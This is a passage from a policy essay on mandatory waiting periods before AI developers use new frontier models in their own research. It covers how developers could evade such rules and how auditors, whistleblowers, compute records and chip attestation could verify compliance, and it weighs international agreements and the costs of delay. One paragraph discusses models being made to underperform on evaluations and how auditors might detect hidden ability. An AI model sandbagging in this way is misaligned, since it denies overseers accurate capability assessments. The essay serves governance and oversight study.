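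All the models were Claude models, and the task was an open conflict between two goals rather than a search for hidden bugs, so the experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers are bad at finding faults. It does suggest that checking every part can still leave the whole unprotected, much as four crews at Minot each relied on someone else to check the warheads.

Comprehension audits could have a similar weakness, because a team can pass with a different person answering each question. Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to know everything about a large contribution. But auditors could require each team to name one person who can explain how the parts behave together and has the authority to change any of them.

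## What makes a checkpoint hard to evade

A developer can follow the wording of a waiting period and lose almost no time. It can choose which date counts as the end of training, describe capability research as safety research, keep each model just below the rule's threshold, have another company do the work, or claim an emergency. Careful drafting can close most of these gaps, but it usually delays some harmless work or gives an official more discretion.

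### A finish date that the company chooses

Anthropic's promise, as Häggström quotes it, applies for "the first 14 days after training each model". The company decides when training ended, and it could gain by choosing an early or a late date. If the date is early, the 14 days pass while engineers are still tuning the model, so the version researchers start using on day 15 is not the one testers examined. If the date is late, researchers can use unfinished copies in the meantime, because the promise, read literally, does not restrict a model until its training is over.

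annawang's rule removes both options by starting the clock when a copy's fingerprint reaches an auditor, so a developer that files late delays only itself. The rule also reaches unfinished models. A whole family comes under it once any copy, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.

Repairing a model changes its fingerprint, so the waiting period starts over. Suppose the wait is 10 days, testers find a serious fault on day 8, and engineers fix it in three days. The faulty copy becomes available on day 10 and the repaired one on day 21, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to use the faulty copy. An auditor with the power to hold that copy back could prevent this. Alternatively, the auditor could count the days already waited toward the repaired copy's wait if the change was small, but someone would have to decide which changes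 are small.

A fingerprint also covers only the numbers inside the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers on self-improving systems, and the largest group, 393 papers, concerned systems that improve while in use. Some of these systems rewrite the software around the model, such as its tools, stored notes and instructions, which can make the system more capable without changing the fingerprint. Others adjust the model's numbers as they work, so a strict rule would keep restarting the waiting period. A developer could file the surrounding software along with the model, but drafters would still have to decide how much change makes a system new.

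### Capability research under a safety label

Larsen and Dean would classify work by its effect. Anything that improves capability counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so a team can't escape the definition by renaming its project. But if a waiting period used this definition, safety researchers couldn't use the new model for much of their own work. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's computing budget, capability research takes 64%, and research with little effect on capability takes 4%. Larsen and Dean admit there are many edge cases.

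The AI Futures Project would have companies publish exempt safety work so that auditors do not have to draw this line. Everything would be public by default, except kinds of code that auditors had agreed in advance to keep secret, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask to withhold more. The auditors would have the complete records and make sure that any advance in capability was made public.

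Even so, a company could profit from a discovery for months before publishing it. A publication deadline would shorten that head start, and a stricter rule could bar the company from using a result in its own frontier training until it was public. Publication also informs foreign competitors, so the AI Futures Project would not ask US companies to publish all their AI research without an international deal.

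Random sampling takes less work. Larsen and Dean suggest that each company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects every two weeks, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it uses. If 5% of the exempt computing power actually went to capability research, one sample would have a 79% chance of including at least one such project. If the share were 1%, the chance would be 26% for one sample but nearly 100% over a year. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

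### Steps too small to trigger the rule

When Congress exempted smaller mergers from advance notice, companies made more of them, and a capability threshold could have a similar effect. Suppose a wait applies to any model that scores at least five points higher than its predecessor on some index. A developer that improves its models four points at a time could gain 20 points over five models without waiting. If the rule instead compares each model with the last one to complete a wait, as annawang proposes, the second model is eight points higher and has to wait. Some models would still be exempt, but none could be more than four points better than one that had waited.

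Some new models already improve on earlier ones by an amount that is hard to classify. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, describes an internal-only model that Anthropic considered "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the jump was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and lawyers could argue over whether that includes a model like this one for longer than the waiting period itself.

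A developer might also make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could detect this by briefly training the model on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI search the company's research for signs that it taught the model to underperform. Tests the company has never seen would also help. annawang proposes a penalty for a developer that claims a model is exempt and later finds that it is not, but does not set the amount.

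A rule that covers every model needs no capability threshold, but it would also delay small, cheap models that add nothing to the danger. annawang would exempt models below a fixed level of capability. elifland and romeo mention a version that allows a new model if it is no more capable than those the company trained a set number of months earlier, although this brings back the need to measure capability.

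Brinton's rule would let companies use only publicly released models in their research, and anyone can see when a model has been released. The rule would have made a difference in 2026. Brinton calculates that between late February and late September, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's version of the Epoch index.

### Work done by another company

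Suppose two developers finish new models on the same day, and each is under a 60-day wait that covers only its own models. If each sells the other access, both can use a new model for their research the next day. The wait therefore has to cover any new model a developer uses, whoever owns it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, concludes that auditors would have to check whether a company was using other companies' models for its AI research, and whether its customers were doing such research and passing back the results.

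Customers' privacy makes the second of these hard to check. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record what customers ask a model to do, except when a customer's contract forbids the company to keep their data. A friendly firm with such a contract could run experiments on the newest model without leaving a transcript. Larsen and Dean count outside computing power among their greatest worries because the rule can fail there without anyone lying. For example, a researcher might buy a dataset without asking which model produced it.

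The AI Futures Project's ban on buying AI-generated data would deal with that case, but it would also hurt honest data suppliers, most of whom probably use AI. Applying the wait to outside users would close the gap more fully, but it would also stop universities and start-ups from using the newest models in their own AI research. If small firms were exempt, large ones could hire them to avoid the wait.

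### Emergencies that do not end

annawang's emergency exception needs a second approval. After an auditor releases a copy early, a standards body or the legislature must confirm or revoke the decision within a set number of days. The auditor can act at once, which matters during an attack, but cannot extend the exception alone.

Exceptions often stay in force after the reason for them has gone. NASA waived its constraint on shuttle launches for six flights in a row, and the thieves at Ronin used a temporary permission that nobody had cancelled. An exception should therefore end access to the model automatically unless somebody renews it. Revoking an exception can't make staff forget what they learned from using the model in an emergency, but the rule could at least forbid the company to train its next model on that work.

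Frequent exceptions would not always indicate abuse. If criminals with new AI models attacked every week, defenders might need early access every week. A standing exemption for security work, which Anthropic's waiting period already includes, would be more honest than declaring a permanent emergency, but it would bring back the problem of labels, because developers could call other work security work to avoid the wait.

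### How outsiders could check

According to Lifland, auditors checking any such rule have to confirm both that the computing they can see is what the company claims and that no other computing is hidden from them. A company that passed the first check could still run a forbidden model in an undeclared data centre.

Larsen and Dean propose a database with an entry for every job, recording who ran it, when, on which chips, with which model and data, and which other jobs it started. An auditor could then trace a training run back to the agent that launched it and see whether that agent was running on a model still in its waiting period. The company would publish totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. At first the figures would form part of the safety framework that California law requires. Later they would go into financial filings or a similar channel where false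 statements carry real liability. Executives who could be liable would want to make sure the numbers were right, but this does not help if the executives are lying.

Larsen and Dean think a determined cheater could defeat the basic version, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would still leave room to cheat. If a company could use only 20% of its computing power for capability research, secretly adding another 6% would give that research 30% more computing power than the rule allowed. Under a waiting period, the company's whole research staff could get advice from the new model running on a small hidden cluster.

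Records can be false, so engineers are developing technical ways to check them. In software attestation, a protected part of the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and model it has loaded and signs it with a secret key. An auditor can compare that fingerprint with the one the developer filed. Auditors could also rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the filed model and check whether the answers match. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that an answer came from the filed model without revealing the model, but such proofs currently take far more computing than producing the answer. Taps on the cables between chips could help auditors distinguish training a model from running one, because chips that train a model together exchange much more data.

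| Method | What it could establish | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Which model did which work, and for whom | Companies measure some of this internally; audited disclosure is a proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether staff used a new model in capability research | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Publication of exempt work | Whether exempt work was really safety research | Voluntary; a duty to publish is a proposal |
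| Protected whistleblowing | False labels, undeclared data centres, orders to conceal | Partial protection in California |
| Software attestation | Whether a chip ran the filed model | Not ready for this use |
| Hardware checks | Whether chips were training a model or running one | In development |

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that the technical verification tools are not ready to deploy. For now, verification would have to rely mostly on embedded evaluators and whistleblowers, which the AI Futures Project thinks may be enough inside one country. It suggests that if penalties were harsh, interviews with protected whistleblowers might suffice to verify how a company divides its computing power. But nobody has published a test of how reliably evaluators can tell AI research from other uses of a model. Chen and colleagues write that the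 least populated niche in their field is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance.

Not all the verification tools under development suit a waiting period. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checks that chips are used only to run permitted models from checks that training stays within agreed limits. The first kind is easier and would suit a complete halt to training. But a company under a waiting period continues training, so these checks would cover only some of its data centres.

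### Who the checkers answer to

Boeing chose, managed and paid the employees who certified its aircraft for the FAA. An AI developer that hires its own evaluators and can end their contract has similar power over them. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could certify independent auditors, as it does with the bodies that accredit colleges, or create its own agency. With certification alone, a developer could still look for a more lenient auditor. A stronger safeguard would be a levy on all large developers, which a public body would use to assign evaluators for fixed terms. Only that body could remove them, so no developer could choose or dismiss its own. Developers might still win concessions in return for the levy, as drug companies did when the FDA accepted deadlines in return for their fees.

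The AI Futures Project also lists rival companies' staff as possible auditors. They would have good reason to look hard for violations, but the company they inspected would want to hide its secrets from them.

Anthropic can require narrow redactions in its evaluators' reports, and OpenAI can also ask for delays. In a report on how fast research is moving, most of the important evidence may be confidential. A report on a waiting period can be much shorter. Its readers need the model's fingerprint, the two dates and a statement of whether evaluators found forbidden use, none of which would help a competitor much. A rule could bar the company from redacting those items. The AI Futures Project also notes that an AI auditor can examine secret material and then have its memory erased, so the company would have less to fear from giving it full access. The auditor would need to run on a model the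 company did not train.

METR's reviews suggest that evaluators can form an independent opinion even under weak terms. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. It is harder to predict how evaluators would behave if their opinion could stop a company's work. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model able to do great harm is safe. Approvals would rest on personal judgement, under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. This is a good reason to give evaluators questions of fact where possible, such as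 whether 60 days have passed. But a rule limited to such questions would allow a dangerous model to proceed once the 60 days were over.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

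The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages and the investigation are not public. Under either account, the line between doing the job and breaking the rules was in dispute. A law could draw that line in advance by listing what employees may tell an accredited evaluator, letting evaluators interview any employee in private, and requiring a company to satisfy an outside body before dismissing someone over such a conversation. With such a law in place, if OpenAI's account is correct, its staff would have known what they could not share,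 and if the researchers' account is correct, the company could not have fired them for what they shared.

California's 2025 law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. If the protection were wider, some employees would use it as a pretext to leak trade secrets, and companies might tell fewer people about sensitive projects.

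### Rivals outside the rule

Even a well-drafted national rule does not bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in raw capability by about four to eight months. If American development stopped, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies gain much of their progress from American work, and they would have less to copy if that work slowed. They use American algorithms and train their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation.

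In the earlier illustration, a 60-day wait caused a delay of about 100 days over four generations, less than even the lower estimate of the lead. A nine-month wait caused a delay of about ten months, more than the whole lead but less than the year that China might need. These comparisons are rough, and other estimates of the available time are shorter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

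The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a foreign state. If spies can copy a model within a week of its completion, the company's lead is only a week, however fast it built the model. A company that improved its security while it slowed its research might therefore have a larger lead when it reached the most dangerous abilities.

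But during a 60-day waiting period, when the company's own researchers may not use the finished model, a foreign laboratory that stole it on the first day could use it immediately. Lifland warns that unused discoveries could also leak to China if a rule delayed training runs but let research continue. Security therefore has to improve before the waits become long.

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues that a slowdown by one country alone does not work and turns to ways in which the two could check each other. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, but is more open to pacing with an adjustable speed. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That depends on officials noticing in time. When the estimate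 of the lead ranges from four months to eight, and either side may have models it has not shown, they could easily notice too late.

On balance, the China objection is weak against a wait of a few weeks but strong against the many-year slowdown Lifland wants, which is why he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### A proposed agreement between states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such an agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ basic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, a form of multi-party approval between states. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training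 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers built tamper-resistant monitoring into them.

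The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to verify, since a few people can work on an algorithm without a data centre. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but that further advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist. The agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian control. It could also expose secrets to inspectors. If only the United States and China joined and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect another country would catch up in a couple of years.

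The supply of chips makes such a plan more realistic than a treaty on ordinary software. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage, and that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. If states signed a treaty tomorrow, David expects they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let states switch them back on.

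By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had taken a much smaller step. Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What friction costs

Delay postpones benefits as well as dangers. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a delay of even a few months. Making a company wait before it uses a model to build a successor delays fewer benefits than blocking sales of the model, because doctors and scientists can still use each model as soon as the company releases it and wait longer only for later ones.

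*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this trade-off. In it, a regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe within limits on how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. Extra computing power for safety research can come from customers, which doesn't delay new capabilities, or from capability research, which does. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also keeps society at each level of danger for longer.

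In Gan's baseline, the regulator takes computing power from customers early and gives it to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous world. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. This seriously challenges the case for friction, because almost all the gain comes without slowing capability research. But the result depends on Gan's chosen limits on delay and lost service, and on how well extra computing power produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. If safety research needs time for people to think and argue more than it needs chips, delay would be worth more than it is in the model.

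Friction can also protect the leading companies. Audits and records cost a start-up proportionally more, and a company with many older models has more to work with during a wait. If some of those models are for internal use only, a newcomer cannot buy access to them. Brinton's rule would remove that last advantage. Leading companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

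Governments could abuse any power to open or close a checkpoint. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on computing power are less open to such abuse, because they bind every company equally and a false figure is easier to expose than a biased judgement. A fixed wait has the same advantage until an agency grants exceptions or extensions. To limit favouritism, a law could require extensions to cover every model above a stated level of ability, with published reasons and an early expiry date. Lifland expects disputed judgements in any case, but still thinks the government should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

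The last drawback is that progress can speed up suddenly when a rule ends. If only training runs stop, researchers keep finding better methods and apply them all at once when training resumes. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Finished models also accumulate during long waits. In the earlier illustration, dropping a nine-month wait on one particular day made research eight times as fast overnight.

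*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends brakes that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate. A waiting period could also end gradually. If a nine-month wait became one day shorter every day, the cutoff date for permitted models would advance by two days each day, and researchers would receive the stored models in order over the next nine months. A government that dropped the rule in a panic about a foreign rival would be unlikely to follow such a schedule.
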